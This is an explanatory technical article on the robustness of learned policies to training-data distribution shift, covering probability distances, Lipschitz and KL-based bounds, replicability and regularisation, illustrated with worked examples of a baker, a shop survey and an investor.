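# Robustness of learned policies' performance to shifts in the training data distribution

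## What does it mean for a learned policy to be robust to a shift in its training data?

A learned policy is a rule for acting that an algorithm produces from data, such as an ordering rule that a shop computes from past sales or a controller that imitates recordings of an expert driver. The source of the data can change because sensors drift, clerks log entries wrongly, or customers differ from one year to the next in ways that nobody recorded. The algorithm may then produce a different policy, which may perform better or worse. Robustness to a shift in the training data means that a small change in the source can cause only a small change in how well the resulting policy performs. It is a property of the algorithm together with its task, since a finished policy stays the same if the data source changes later.

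### From the training distribution to a score

The data points come from a probability distribution P, the training distribution, and n independent draws from it make up a sample S. A learner, which is an algorithm A, turns the sample into a policy A(S), a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In the simplest case there is nothing to observe and the policy is a single decision, such as a price. The policy then acts in an evaluation distribution, or in a whole environment, and earns a score there. Because the sample is random, so is the score. Its average over all samples of size n is the expected performance:

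F_n(P) = average score of A(S), where S consists of n independent draws from P.

Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, use this chain to study decisions about stock, prices and rentals that rest on past data.

Consider a baker who decides each evening whether to make one special cake for the next day. A customer asks for the cake on 80% of days. The baker scores 1 when decision and demand match (a cake and a customer, or neither) and 0 otherwise, so baking earns 0.8 on average and not baking earns 0.2. She looks at the records of three past days and bakes if at least two of them show a request. If each record shows a request with probability p, she bakes with probability 3p² − 2p³, and

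F_3(P) = 0.2 + 0.6 (3p² − 2p³).

With accurate records p is 0.8, she bakes with probability 0.896, and F_3(P) is 0.738.

Her rule is sample average approximation (SAA), which means choosing the decision that does best on average over the sample. Machine learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. Regret is the gap between the best achievable performance and the performance obtained. Always baking would earn 0.8, so the baker's regret is 0.062.

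Robustness does not guarantee low regret. If a baker never bakes, whatever the records show, no shift can change F_n, but the regret is always 0.6. A proof that F_n barely changes is therefore useful in practice only if the learner already performs well.

The definition of F_n(P) also simplifies the problem by drawing all n points from one distribution. Besbes and colleagues let each past observation have its own distribution, within a fixed distance of the future one, and prove that this can matter in small samples. They use a variant of the ski-rental problem, in which someone must buy skis or keep renting without knowing how long the trip will last. With two data points, drawing each from a different distribution can degrade SAA's performance strictly more than drawing both from any single shifted distribution. As the sample size goes to infinity, under mild conditions, the worst single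 distribution again bounds the degradation.

### Which distribution moves

A shift can affect the training distribution, the evaluation distribution or both. Suppose the baker's assistant forgets to note some requests, so the records show a request on only 70% of days, while the true rate is still 80%. Then only the training distribution has shifted. If the records are accurate but demand falls tomorrow, only the evaluation distribution shifts. If demand fell some time ago and the records reflect the fall, both have shifted.

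| What moves | Records show a request | Customers ask | Expected performance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 0.738 | 0.062 |
| Training data only | 70% | 80% | 0.670 | 0.130 |
| Evaluation only | 80% | 70% | 0.658 | 0.042 |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 0.614 | 0.086 |

When only the evaluation changes, performance falls but regret shrinks, because the best achievable performance drops to 0.7 and a wrong decision now reduces performance by less. When only the training data change, the best achievable performance stays constant, so every loss in F_n raises regret by the same amount (about 0.07 for the baker). Strictly speaking, robustness to a shift in the training data concerns this second case, where the training distribution changes from P to Q and the evaluation stays the same.

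The literature uses "robust" for all of these cases, so the main results need to be sorted by case. Besbes and colleagues study training data that shifts while the evaluation distribution stays fixed. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, study a controller designed with a slightly wrong transition kernel, the rule that gives the distribution of the next state after a state and an action. In one problem, they compare the optimal cost under the wrong kernel with the optimal cost under the true one, so the policy and the kernel used to evaluate it change together. In the other, they run the policy that is optimal for the wrong kernel on the true system and ask whether its cost approaches the true optimum as the wrong kernel approaches the true one. Only the training side changes in this second problem, which is the one that corresponds to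 F_n. A good estimate of the optimal cost does not guarantee that a policy designed for the wrong model will come close to achieving it.

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, fit functions to noisy data and track the smallest average loss on those same data, so the noise affects both the choice of function and its score. Their definition of robustness is in one respect stricter than continuity of F_n at each sample size. The whole distribution of the estimated loss under Q must stay close to its distribution under P, and a single limit on the size of the shift must work for every sample size above some threshold. *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (2024) extends the question from the estimated loss to the learned function.

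Robotics research usually distinguishes training-time robustness from testing-time robustness. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to offline reinforcement learning, which learns to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. Training-time robustness here means robustness to corrupted recordings, and testing-time robustness means robustness to deployment conditions that differ from those of training. The paper's main experiments disturb the joint torques of simulated walking robots after training, so they are among the cases where only the evaluation conditions change.

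### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function f of one number is continuous at x if we can keep f(y) as close to f(x) as we like by taking y close enough to x. A step function that equals 0 below 1 and 1 from there on is not continuous at 1. Continuity rules out jumps, but it doesn't limit how much the output can change relative to the input. For example, the square root is continuous at 0, but moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as far, and this ratio grows without limit as the move gets smaller.

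The Lipschitz constant supplies the rate. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs, so it is 3 for f(x) = 3x and infinite for both the step and the square root. A finite constant L gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|,

which rules out jumps and also caps the effect of any given change.

F_n takes a distribution as its input, so a distance d(P, Q) between distributions has to replace |x − y|. The size of the shift is ε = d(P, Q). F_n is continuous at P if F_n(Q) comes arbitrarily close to F_n(P) once ε is small enough. It has a finite Lipschitz constant if some number L satisfies

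|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ L ε for all P and Q,

and the smallest such L is the constant.

For the baker, a natural distance is the difference between two request probabilities. The slope of F_3 is then 3.6 p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.9 when p = ½. Records that understate requests by ten percentage points can therefore lower her performance by at most 0.09; in the table, they lower it by 0.07. If she looked at one day's record instead of three, the Lipschitz constant would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Because the constant depends on the sample size, a claim that a learner "is Lipschitz" is incomplete without a sample size or a statement that the same constant holds for every sample size.

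### Three distances between distributions

The baker's records can hold only two values, so there is little room for disagreement about how to measure the distance between two distributions. For prices, demands or sensor readings, there are many distances to choose from. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten and shows that a sequence of distributions can converge in one but not in another. Work on decisions learned from data relies on a few of these.

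Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It also equals the smallest achievable probability that two points differ when one is drawn from each distribution and the draws may depend on each other. Some authors, including Kara and Yüksel, double it, as does the textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), so their value of 2 corresponds to 1 here.

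The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For distributions on the real line, it equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value at or below each point.

Kolmogorov distance is defined only for real-valued data and is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. It never exceeds total variation, which is the largest difference in probability over all events, including those of the form "the value is at most t".

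Two small cases show how far apart the three can be.

| Shift | Total variation | Kolmogorov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data point moves from 1 to 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% of data points move from 1 to 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the event "the value is exactly 1" has probability 1 before the shift and 0 after it, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Kolmogorov distance is also 1, because the cumulative distribution functions differ by 1 between 0.99 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, because all the probability moves a distance of 0.01. In the bottom row, all three distances are 0.01, because no event's probability changes by more than 0.01, the cumulative distribution functions differ by 0.01 between 0 and 1, and one hundredth of the probability moves a distance of 1.

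Whether the top row is a small shift therefore depends on the choice of distance. Its total variation distance is the largest possible, but its Wasserstein distance is the same as that from changing one data point in a hundred from 1 to 0. Wasserstein distance also depends on the units. If the values are in euros and the analyst converts them to cents, the top row's Wasserstein distance rises from 0.01 to 1, while the other two distances do not change.

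The disagreement can also run the other way. Gibbs and Su give an example in which a share 1/k of the probability moves from 0 out to the point k. As k grows, total variation falls to zero, but the Wasserstein distance remains 1, because ever fewer points travel ever farther. Data within a bounded range exclude this. If all values lie in an interval of length M, then

Wasserstein ≤ M × Kolmogorov ≤ M × total variation.

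A guarantee against every Wasserstein shift of size Mε therefore covers every total variation shift of size ε. In general, total variation is not bounded by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, but it is if the data can take only finitely many values. For example, with prices in whole cents, total variation is at most 100 times the Wasserstein distance in euros, and the top row of the table attains that limit.

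Besbes and colleagues distinguish the two distances by the errors they allow. Under a Wasserstein distance of ε, every data point can be wrong by ε, while under a Kolmogorov distance of ε, a fraction ε of the points can be wrong by any amount. A scale with a slight offset produces the first kind of error, and an occasional misplaced decimal point produces the second. Choosing a distance therefore means assuming how the data are likely to go wrong, and the choice matters because some decisions work under one kind of shift and fail under another.

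Total variation and Wasserstein distance each bound how much the average score of a fixed decision can differ between P and Q. If the score, as a function of the data point, always lies between 0 and M, its average differs by at most M times the total variation distance. If the score instead has Lipschitz constant L, its average differs by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. In both bounds, the decision stays fixed and only the evaluation distribution changes. Bounding F_n is difficult mainly because the learner may choose a different decision when the training data change, and neither bound limits how different that decision will be.

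### Weak convergence

Some theorems use a notion of convergence instead of a numerical distance. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to P if the average of every bounded continuous function under those distributions converges to its average under P. Because the functions are continuous, moving points slightly changes these averages only slightly. For example, as k grows, the distribution with all its probability at 1 − 1/k converges weakly to the one with all its probability at 1, although the total variation distance between them is 1 for every k.

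Bariletto and Walker (2026), in *On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence*, illustrate the same gap with smooth densities. They take the density 1 + cos(2πjx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which ripples around the uniform density with j waves. As j grows, the distribution converges weakly to the uniform one, and the Kolmogorov distance between them, 1/(2πj), goes to zero. The total variation distance stays at 1/π, about 0.32, because the probability that x lies under a crest exceeds its value under the uniform distribution by this amount, however narrow the crests become.

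Convergence in total variation, Wasserstein or Kolmogorov distance implies weak convergence. For data in a bounded range, Wasserstein convergence and weak convergence are equivalent. An F_n that is continuous under weak convergence is also continuous in total variation, because continuity under weak convergence must hold along more sequences approaching P, but the converse can fail. Gibbs and Su note that in classical robust statistics, a statistic is robust when it is continuous under weak convergence.

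Weak convergence also matters because it is usually the most that someone estimating a system from observed data can hope for, which is why Kara and Yüksel extend their analysis to it. The empirical distribution of a finite sample places all its probability on n points. If the true distribution has a density, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 for every n, while the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov distances shrink towards zero as data in a bounded range accumulate.

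### A different property: robustness to disturbed observations

A policy can also be robust to errors in the states it observes after training, with no change in the training data. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, study this for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of an expert. A faulty sensor or an adversary reports a state slightly different from the true one. The policy acts on the reported state, but the true state determines what happens next. The relevant Lipschitz constant here, L_π, is that of the policy itself, the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input.

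Wu and colleagues prove that a small L_π limits the damage. Take a policy that chooses its actions at random, rewards between 0 and R_max, and a discount factor γ, the weight below 1 by which each further step counts for less. For small enough disturbances of size r, the policy loses at most

L_π r R_max / (1 − γ)².

The total discounted reward can never exceed R_max / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when L_π r is below 1 − γ. For this to hold with γ = 0.99, a disturbance must change the action probabilities by less than 0.01 in total variation.

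The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Wu and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated humanoid robot, one with a penalty that kept its Lipschitz constant small and one without. Under adversarial disturbances, the average reward was 3,548 with the penalty and 2,348 without it, with a spread of more than 1,000 between episodes in both cases. Without disturbances, the constrained policy's reward was slightly lower, 5,313 against 5,399, and too tight a limit lowers the reward further. A small Lipschitz constant does not directly protect against the torque faults that Ayabe and colleagues simulate, because those faults alter the action after the policy has chosen it.

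Both humanoid policies learned from the same demonstrations, so comparing them gives no information about F_n, and in general the two Lipschitz constants need not be related. The baker's policy is either always to bake or never to bake. It ignores all observations, so L_π = 0, yet one missed request in her records can reverse it. Conversely, a learner that returned the same erratic controller whatever the data would have a constant F_n, but the slightest sensor error could change that controller's action.

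## How far can a small shift move average performance at a given sample size?

If scores are bounded and the sample size n is fixed, expected performance F_n is continuous in total variation distance for every learner, even one that switches to a completely different policy when one data point changes. This is because F_n averages over all the samples the training distribution could produce, and a small shift only slightly changes how often each sample occurs. How small the shift must be to keep the change in F_n below a given size depends on n.

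The baker follows a majority rule with three records, and the example here is a larger version of that rule. A shop shows a new checkout page to n visitors, with n odd, and asks each whether they like it. Each visitor answers yes with probability p. The shop deploys the new page (option 1) if most answers are yes, and otherwise keeps the old page (option 2). The evaluation stays fixed, with option 1 scoring 1 and option 2 scoring 0, so F_n is the probability that the shop deploys option 1. A slightly friendlier wording of the question moves p from 0.50 to 0.51 without making either page better or worse.

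### Why F_n has no jumps

Suppose first that a data point can take only finitely many values. Let r(s) be the score of the policy that the learner produces from the sample s = (s₁, …, s_n). Independent draws from P produce this sample with probability P(s₁) × … × P(s_n), so

F_n(P) = Σ r(s) P(s₁) P(s₂) … P(s_n), summed over all possible samples s.

This is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it varies continuously with them. The learner's rule affects only the fixed numbers r(s), so the polynomial is continuous even if r(s) changes abruptly from one sample to the next.

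For yes/no data, *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) groups the samples by their number of successes j. If a_j is the learner's average score on samples with j successes, then F_n(p) is the average of a_j when j follows the binomial distribution, and its slope is

F_n′(p) = average of a_j (j − np) / (p(1 − p)).

With scores between 0 and 1, this slope is largest when a_j is 1 for every j above np and 0 otherwise. At p = ½ this is the majority rule, so no learner has a steeper F_n there. The majority rule's slope at that point is about 0.8√n, because the number of successes typically differs from its mean by an amount proportional to √n.

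For general data, we can treat the whole sample as one random object. Write P^n for the distribution of n independent draws from P, and TV for total variation distance. The total variation bound on the average score of a fixed decision, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves for any bounded function, applies to r as well and gives

|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ B · TV(P^n, Q^n),

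where B is the length of a range that contains every possible score. If the learner also uses random numbers of its own, r(s) is its average score on s and the argument still works. Bounded scores are essential. A value that occurs with probability 0 under P and ε under Q could trigger a policy with an enormous loss, and without a cap on that loss ε alone cannot limit the change in F_n.

### A bound proportional to n

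It remains to relate TV(P^n, Q^n) to the size of the shift in a single data point, ε = TV(P, Q). Total variation is the smallest achievable probability that two paired draws differ. We can therefore pair the i-th point of a sample from P with the i-th point of a sample from Q so that they differ with probability ε. The two samples differ only if at least one of the n pairs differs, which happens with probability at most nε. When the samples coincide, the learner returns the same policy and earns the same score. Hence

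|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ B · n · TV(P, Q).

So for any learner, F_n has a Lipschitz constant of at most Bn in total variation. *Lecture 2* (Mohan, 2019) derives the same inequality by replacing P with Q one data point at a time.

The argument also holds when data points come from different distributions. If the i-th point's distribution shifts by ε_i, the sum of the ε_i replaces nε, so the bound covers the mixed samples that Besbes and colleagues study. If the evaluation distribution also shifts from P to Q, the future draw used to score the policy counts as one more data point, and n becomes n + 1.

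For the shop, ε is 0.01. With three visitors, the bound is 0.03, and the probability of deploying option 1 rises by 0.015. With 101 visitors, the bound is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

### KL divergence and the √n bound

A sharper bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all values x.

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) when x is drawn from P. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if P can produce a value that Q cannot. Exchanging P and Q usually changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance.

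It has two useful properties, both of which Nobel (2023), in *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*, lists. For independent draws it adds up, so KL(P^n‖Q^n) = n · KL(P‖Q). And by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2). Together they give

|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ B · √(n · KL(P‖Q)/2).

Since total variation is symmetric, we may use whichever of KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) is smaller.

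When p moves from ½ to ½ + ε, the KL divergence is −½ ln(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε². Over n visitors the divergence adds up to about 2nε², so the bound is roughly √n · ε instead of nε. The table compares both bounds with exact values for the move from 0.50 to 0.51. Its third column is TV(P^n, Q^n), the largest possible change in average performance for any learner with scores between 0 and 1.

| Visitors n | Rise in F_n under the majority rule | Largest change for any learner | √(n · KL/2) | n · TV |
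|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 10.01 |
| 10,001 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 100.01 |

At n = 101, the probability of deploying option 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and the KL bound is close to the actual change. At n = 10,001, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and neither bound rules anything out. Some rules are even more sensitive to this shift. At this sample size, a shop that required 50.5% of answers to be yes would deploy option 1 with probability 0.16 before the shift and 0.84 after it.

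The third column also measures how well a statistician could detect the shift. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, recall that if P and Q are equally likely beforehand, the best guess at which one produced n data points is right with probability ½(1 + TV(P^n, Q^n)). For the shop this is 0.54 with 101 visitors and 0.84 with 10,001. A learner's average behaviour can therefore change sharply only if the sample contains enough evidence to tell P from Q. Tulsiani shows that telling a fair coin from one with bias ½ + ε takes at least 8/(25ε²) tosses if the answer must be right nine times in ten for either coin. With ε = 0.01 that is 3,200 tosses. Mohan points out that the bound proportional to n is misleading here because it suggests that the required number of tosses grows only like 1/ε.

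### Sampling noise smooths the rule, and more data remove the smoothing

The observed share of yes answers varies around p with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). With 101 visitors, this is five percentage points, so a one-point shift in p is only a fifth of a standard deviation. With 10,001 visitors, it is half a point, and the same shift takes p two standard deviations past the threshold. The rule jumps at an observed share of one half in both cases. F_n averages that jump over the variation in the observed share, which narrows as n grows, so the smoothing disappears in the limit of unlimited data.

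Each sample size has its own finite Lipschitz constant, but for the majority rule no single constant works for all sample sizes. Continuity at every n is therefore weaker than the robustness Guo and colleagues define, which must hold uniformly over large samples. For some learners, the constant does not grow with n. For example, if the shop deployed option 1 with probability equal to the observed share of yes answers, F_n would equal p and its slope would be 1 at every n.

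Collecting more data does not correct distorted data. Asking about a hundred times as many visitors raises the effect of the shop's friendlier wording from 0.08 to 0.48. The same sensitivity to small shifts is useful when the records are accurate. If 51% of visitors really like the new page, the larger survey shows a majority 98% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller one. The learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether the extra percentage point is real.

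### When the effect grows in proportion to n

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) shows that the effect of a small shift can grow in proportion to n as well as √n, so the factor n in the first proof cannot always be replaced by the √n from the shop's survey. Take a learner that withdraws a product if any of n records contains an accident report. If the probability that a record contains a report rises from 0 to 1/n, the probability of withdrawal rises from 0 to 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is more than 0.63 for every n. A rise of 1/n centred on ½ is equally large in total variation, but it can change the average score of a learner with scores between 0 and 1 by at most 1/√n. With 100 records, the first shift raises the probability of withdrawal by about 0.63, while the second changes the average score by at most 0.10.

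Avital and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. Up to constant factors, the total variation distance between n yes/no records with success probability p and n with probability q is the smallest of

1, n|p − q| and √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

The last term is the smaller of the two that grow with n when probabilities are near ½. The term proportional to n becomes the smaller one when the event is so rare that a sample is likely not to include it. A small absolute error in the records can therefore affect rules that respond to a single report of a rare event more than rules that count votes.

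The KL bound is looser in this case. If reports have probability 0 under P and ε under Q, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and KL(P‖Q) is about ε instead of 2ε². With 100 records and ε = 0.001, the probability of withdrawal rises by 0.095. The bound nε gives 0.10 and the KL bound gives 0.22, so it is worth computing both and using the smaller.

No bound that holds for every learner can grow more slowly than √n. Kontorovich proves that for any P and Q, TV(P^n, Q^n) is at least 0.1798 times the smaller of 1 and √n · TV(P, Q), so for any shift, some learner's F_n changes by at least B times this lower bound. A better guarantee has to use properties of the particular learner.

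### Shifts that move every data point slightly

All of these bounds depend on total variation or KL divergence, and they become uninformative when every data point moves a little. If every sensor reading moves from 1 to 0.99, the total variation distance is 1, so the bounds allow F_n to change by its full range. F_n does fall from 1 to 0 at every sample size for a learner that deploys option 1 only if the average reading is at least 1. The readings don't vary within a sample, so averaging them does not smooth out this jump. Finite-sample continuity in total variation therefore does not imply continuity in Wasserstein distance or under weak convergence.

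If measurements have a density, rounding them, however finely, produces a distribution at total variation distance 1 from the original. The empirical distribution of a sample is also at distance 1.

Noise in the readings makes the bounds useful again. If readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the sensor acquires an offset h, the KL divergence is h²/(2σ²), and F_n changes by at most B√n · h/(2σ). With σ = 1, h = 0.01 and 101 readings, the change is at most about 0.05B for any learner.

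### Recorded trajectories

In robot training data, each data point is often a whole recording of T steps. In that case, n is the number of recordings, and TV(P, Q) is the distance between distributions over whole recordings. This distance is at least as large as the distance between the distributions of any single step, and it can be much larger. If the distribution of each step, given everything before it, shifts by at most ε in total variation, TV(P, Q) can be up to Tε.

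With 100 recordings of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.0001, the total variation bound is B · n · T · ε = 10B, which rules out nothing. For 100 separate steps it would be 0.01B. The bound from KL divergence grows more slowly with length. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over recordings is the sum over steps of the average divergence between the step distributions given the past, so the steps need not be independent. If each step contributes at most 2ε², as in the survey, the bound for the 100 recordings is about 0.03B. But a single step that is possible under P and impossible under Q makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. If the reverse divergence is also infinite, only the total variation bound can be used.

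### Average performance and a single training run

F_n is an average over many hypothetical samples, but the shop runs its survey once and picks one page. At n = 101, shifting p from ½ to 0.51 changes F_n by only 0.08, although any single survey scores either 0 or 1. Even without a shift, two surveys of different visitors from the same population reach opposite decisions with probability 2F_n(1 − F_n), which is one half at p = ½ however many visitors answer.

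Researchers call stability between runs "replicability." *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) defines a learner as ρ-replicable if two runs with the same internal random numbers but fresh data return different outputs with probability at most ρ.

The continuity of F_n limits how replicable a learner can be. *Reproducibility in Learning* proves this for a learner that must distinguish a coin with bias ½ − τ from one with bias ½ + τ. The probability that the learner answers "the higher bias" must be low when the bias is ½ − τ and high when it is ½ + τ. The slope of this probability is at most a constant times √n, so it rises from ⅓ to ⅔ over a stretch of biases of length at least of order 1/√n. For every bias within that stretch, two runs disagree with probability above 4/9. A bias drawn at random between ½ − τ and ½ + τ falls in the stretch with probability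 at least of order 1/(τ√n), so the overall probability of disagreement, ρ, must also be at least of that order. The sample size must therefore be at least of order 1/(τ²ρ²), whereas telling the two coins apart takes only about 1/τ². Ignoring constants, reducing disagreement to 1% takes up to ten thousand times as much data.

That is a large number of samples, but it is the most the learner might need. For two biases below ½, *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) gives a lower bound on the expected number of samples that grows only like 1/ρ, and an algorithm in the same paper nearly matches it.

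Reusing the same internal random numbers can make two runs agree more often. Suppose the shop draws its threshold at random between 40% and 60% before the survey and uses the same threshold when it repeats the survey. The two runs then disagree only if the threshold falls between their observed shares. With 10,001 visitors and p = ½, this happens about 3% of the time instead of 50%. But the shop will sometimes reject a page that 55% of visitors like.

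Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, use a related method for policies that act over many steps. Their planner tries the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within a randomly chosen tolerance of the best. They prove that, with high probability, the returned policy is near-optimal and belongs to a list whose length grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. Returning the same policy every time is unattainable even in simple problems. They also prove that the list cannot be very short if the learner has to be accurate and reliable. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the list must contain at least 200 policies, out of roughly 10^120 possible ones.

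Every near-optimal policy on such a list performs almost as well as the best one, so the policy can change from run to run while F_n and the score of each successful run remain stable. In the shop's survey, by contrast, the score of a single run is unstable even though the average is stable. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* requires identical policies, not just similar rewards, arguing that only identical policies make a system's behaviour predictable and open to analysis.

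## When does averaging keep performance stable however large the sample?

Expected performance is equally stable at every sample size n if each data point can change the outcome by no more than a fixed multiple of 1/n. A shift can change more data points in a larger sample, but the limit on each point's effect shrinks in proportion, which cancels the growth. The shop that deploys option 1 with probability equal to the share of yes answers meets this condition, because changing one visitor's answer changes that probability by 1/n. The majority rule doesn't meet it, because one answer can flip the decision.

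### Replacing one data point at a time

Let r(s) again be the score of the policy that the learner produces from the sample s. Suppose that moving any one data point by a distance d changes r by at most L·d/n, whatever the other points are. Then, with W for Wasserstein distance,

|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ L · W(P, Q) for every n.

To prove this, we start with n points drawn from P and switch them to Q one at a time. With the other n − 1 points held fixed, r has Lipschitz constant L/n as a function of the switched point, so each switch changes the average of r by at most (L/n) · W(P, Q). This bound holds for any values of the other points, so it also holds on average over them. After n switches every point comes from Q, and the average of r has changed by at most n · (L/n) · W(P, Q) = L · W(P, Q).

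The argument is Lemma 4.1 in the 2020 preprint by Guo and colleagues, who credit it to earlier work. The final paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

Suppose a workshop sets a cutting machine to the average of n measured lengths and loses €1 for every millimetre the setting is off from the correct length. Moving one measurement by d millimetres moves the setting by d/n, so L is 1. If a worn gauge makes every measurement 0.01 mm too short, the expected loss changes by at most one cent, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. If the measured parts are identical, the total variation bounds don't rule out any change in the expected loss.

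A similar result holds for total variation. If replacing one data point with any other value changes r by at most c/n, the same switching argument gives

|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ c · TV(P, Q) for every n.

For an arbitrary learner whose scores lie in a range of length B, c can be as large as Bn, and the bound is again proportional to n.

The proof also works when only some of the data shift. The average of the individual Wasserstein distances then replaces W(P, Q). If one gauge supplies 5% of the measurements and is off by 0.2 mm, the bound is the same as for an error of 0.01 mm in every measurement.

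### A stable estimate can hide an unstable policy

Guo and colleagues apply the lemma to the smallest average loss that a learner can achieve on its training data, including a penalty on the size of the fitted function. Moving one data point by d changes each candidate function's average loss by at most L·d/n and leaves its penalty unchanged, so the smallest penalized average also changes by at most L·d/n. By Theorem 4.2 in the preprint, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the estimated loss under P and under Q is at most L · W(P, Q) for every n. Guo and colleagues call this quantitative statistical robustness because it gives an explicit rate, which their qualitative definition does not.

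Squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded data, since it grows much faster at an error of 100 than at an error of 1. For such losses the theorem uses the Fortet–Mourier distance, which gives more weight to moving points that lie far from zero. In least-squares regression with linear functions, this weight grows in proportion to the size of the data point. With a polynomial kernel of degree 4, it grows with the seventh power of the size, so a few very large values can make the bound useless.

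Theorem 4.2 concerns the loss that a learner estimates on its own training data, whereas F_n is the score of the resulting policy in a fixed evaluation. The shop's majority rule shows that the same shift can affect the two very differently. Suppose the shop estimates the value of its choice by the share of visitors who agree with it, which is the larger of the two observed shares. With 10,001 visitors, moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the average of this estimate from 0.504 to 0.510, but it raises the probability of deploying option 1 from 0.50 to 0.98.

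Guo and colleagues could not prove a bound of the same kind for the fitted function because, they say, their estimate of how far the function moves is non-linear. They assume that the objective rises from its minimum at least as fast as α times the squared distance. If every candidate's average loss changes by at most u, the minimiser can then move by a distance of order √(u/α). Switching one data point changes the average losses by an amount proportional to 1/n, so under this estimate the minimiser can move by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Over n switches, these moves can add up to an amount proportional to √n, so the lemma no longer gives a constant that works for every sample size.

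### How strong convexity limits the change in the policy

The square root disappears if we compare the slopes of the two objectives instead of their heights. Let θ be the list of numbers that defines the policy, and let the learner minimise

J(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, z_i) over the sample + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where the loss ℓ is convex in θ. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation. It makes J λ-strongly convex, which means that J remains convex after we subtract (λ/2)‖θ‖². With a single parameter and a smooth loss, the slope of J rises by at least λ for every unit that θ increases.

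At the minimum the slope is zero. Now move one data point by d, and suppose that this changes the slope of that point's own loss by at most G·d. The slope of J at the old minimum changes by at most G·d/n. Since the new slope rises by at least λ per unit, it reaches zero within a distance of G·d/(λn), and the new minimum lies there. The argument is the same for several parameters, with gradients in place of slopes. If the score changes by at most K per unit of θ, the lemma applies with L = KG/λ:

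|F_n(P) − F_n(Q)| ≤ (KG/λ) · W(P, Q) for every n.

Some losses have kinks, where a tiny movement of the data point makes the slope jump, so no finite G exists for these losses. But if the slope of the loss never exceeds M in size, replacing one data point changes the slope of J by at most 2M/n. F_n then changes by at most (2KM/λ) · TV(P, Q).

*Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) uses an inequality with the same factor 1/λ. Here, a support vector machine is the function that minimises an average loss plus λ times the function's squared size, within a space of functions defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. If two samples differ in one data point, the inequality limits the difference between their fitted functions to order 1/(λn).

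Learning theorists call a learner algorithmically stable if replacing, adding or removing one data point has little effect on the result. Robustness to a shift also depends on how quickly this effect shrinks as n grows. The table compares a fixed λ of 0.1 with λ = 1/√n, with K and G set to 1. For each, it gives the bound on the effect of moving one data point by a distance of 1, and the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_n.

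| Data points n | One point, λ = 0.1 | Lipschitz constant, λ = 0.1 | One point, λ = 1/√n | Lipschitz constant, λ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Under both choices, the effect of a single data point vanishes as the sample grows. But with λ = 1/√n it vanishes too slowly, so a shift of the same size can have a hundred times the effect with a million data points as with a hundred.

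Some learners reach these bounds. Suppose an investor chooses the position a that maximises a times the average past return, minus λa²/2. That position is the average return divided by λ. If a recording error raises every past return by 0.001, the position rises by 0.01 when λ is 0.1. If λ is instead 1/√n, where n is the number of records, then with a million records λ is 0.001 and the position rises by 1.

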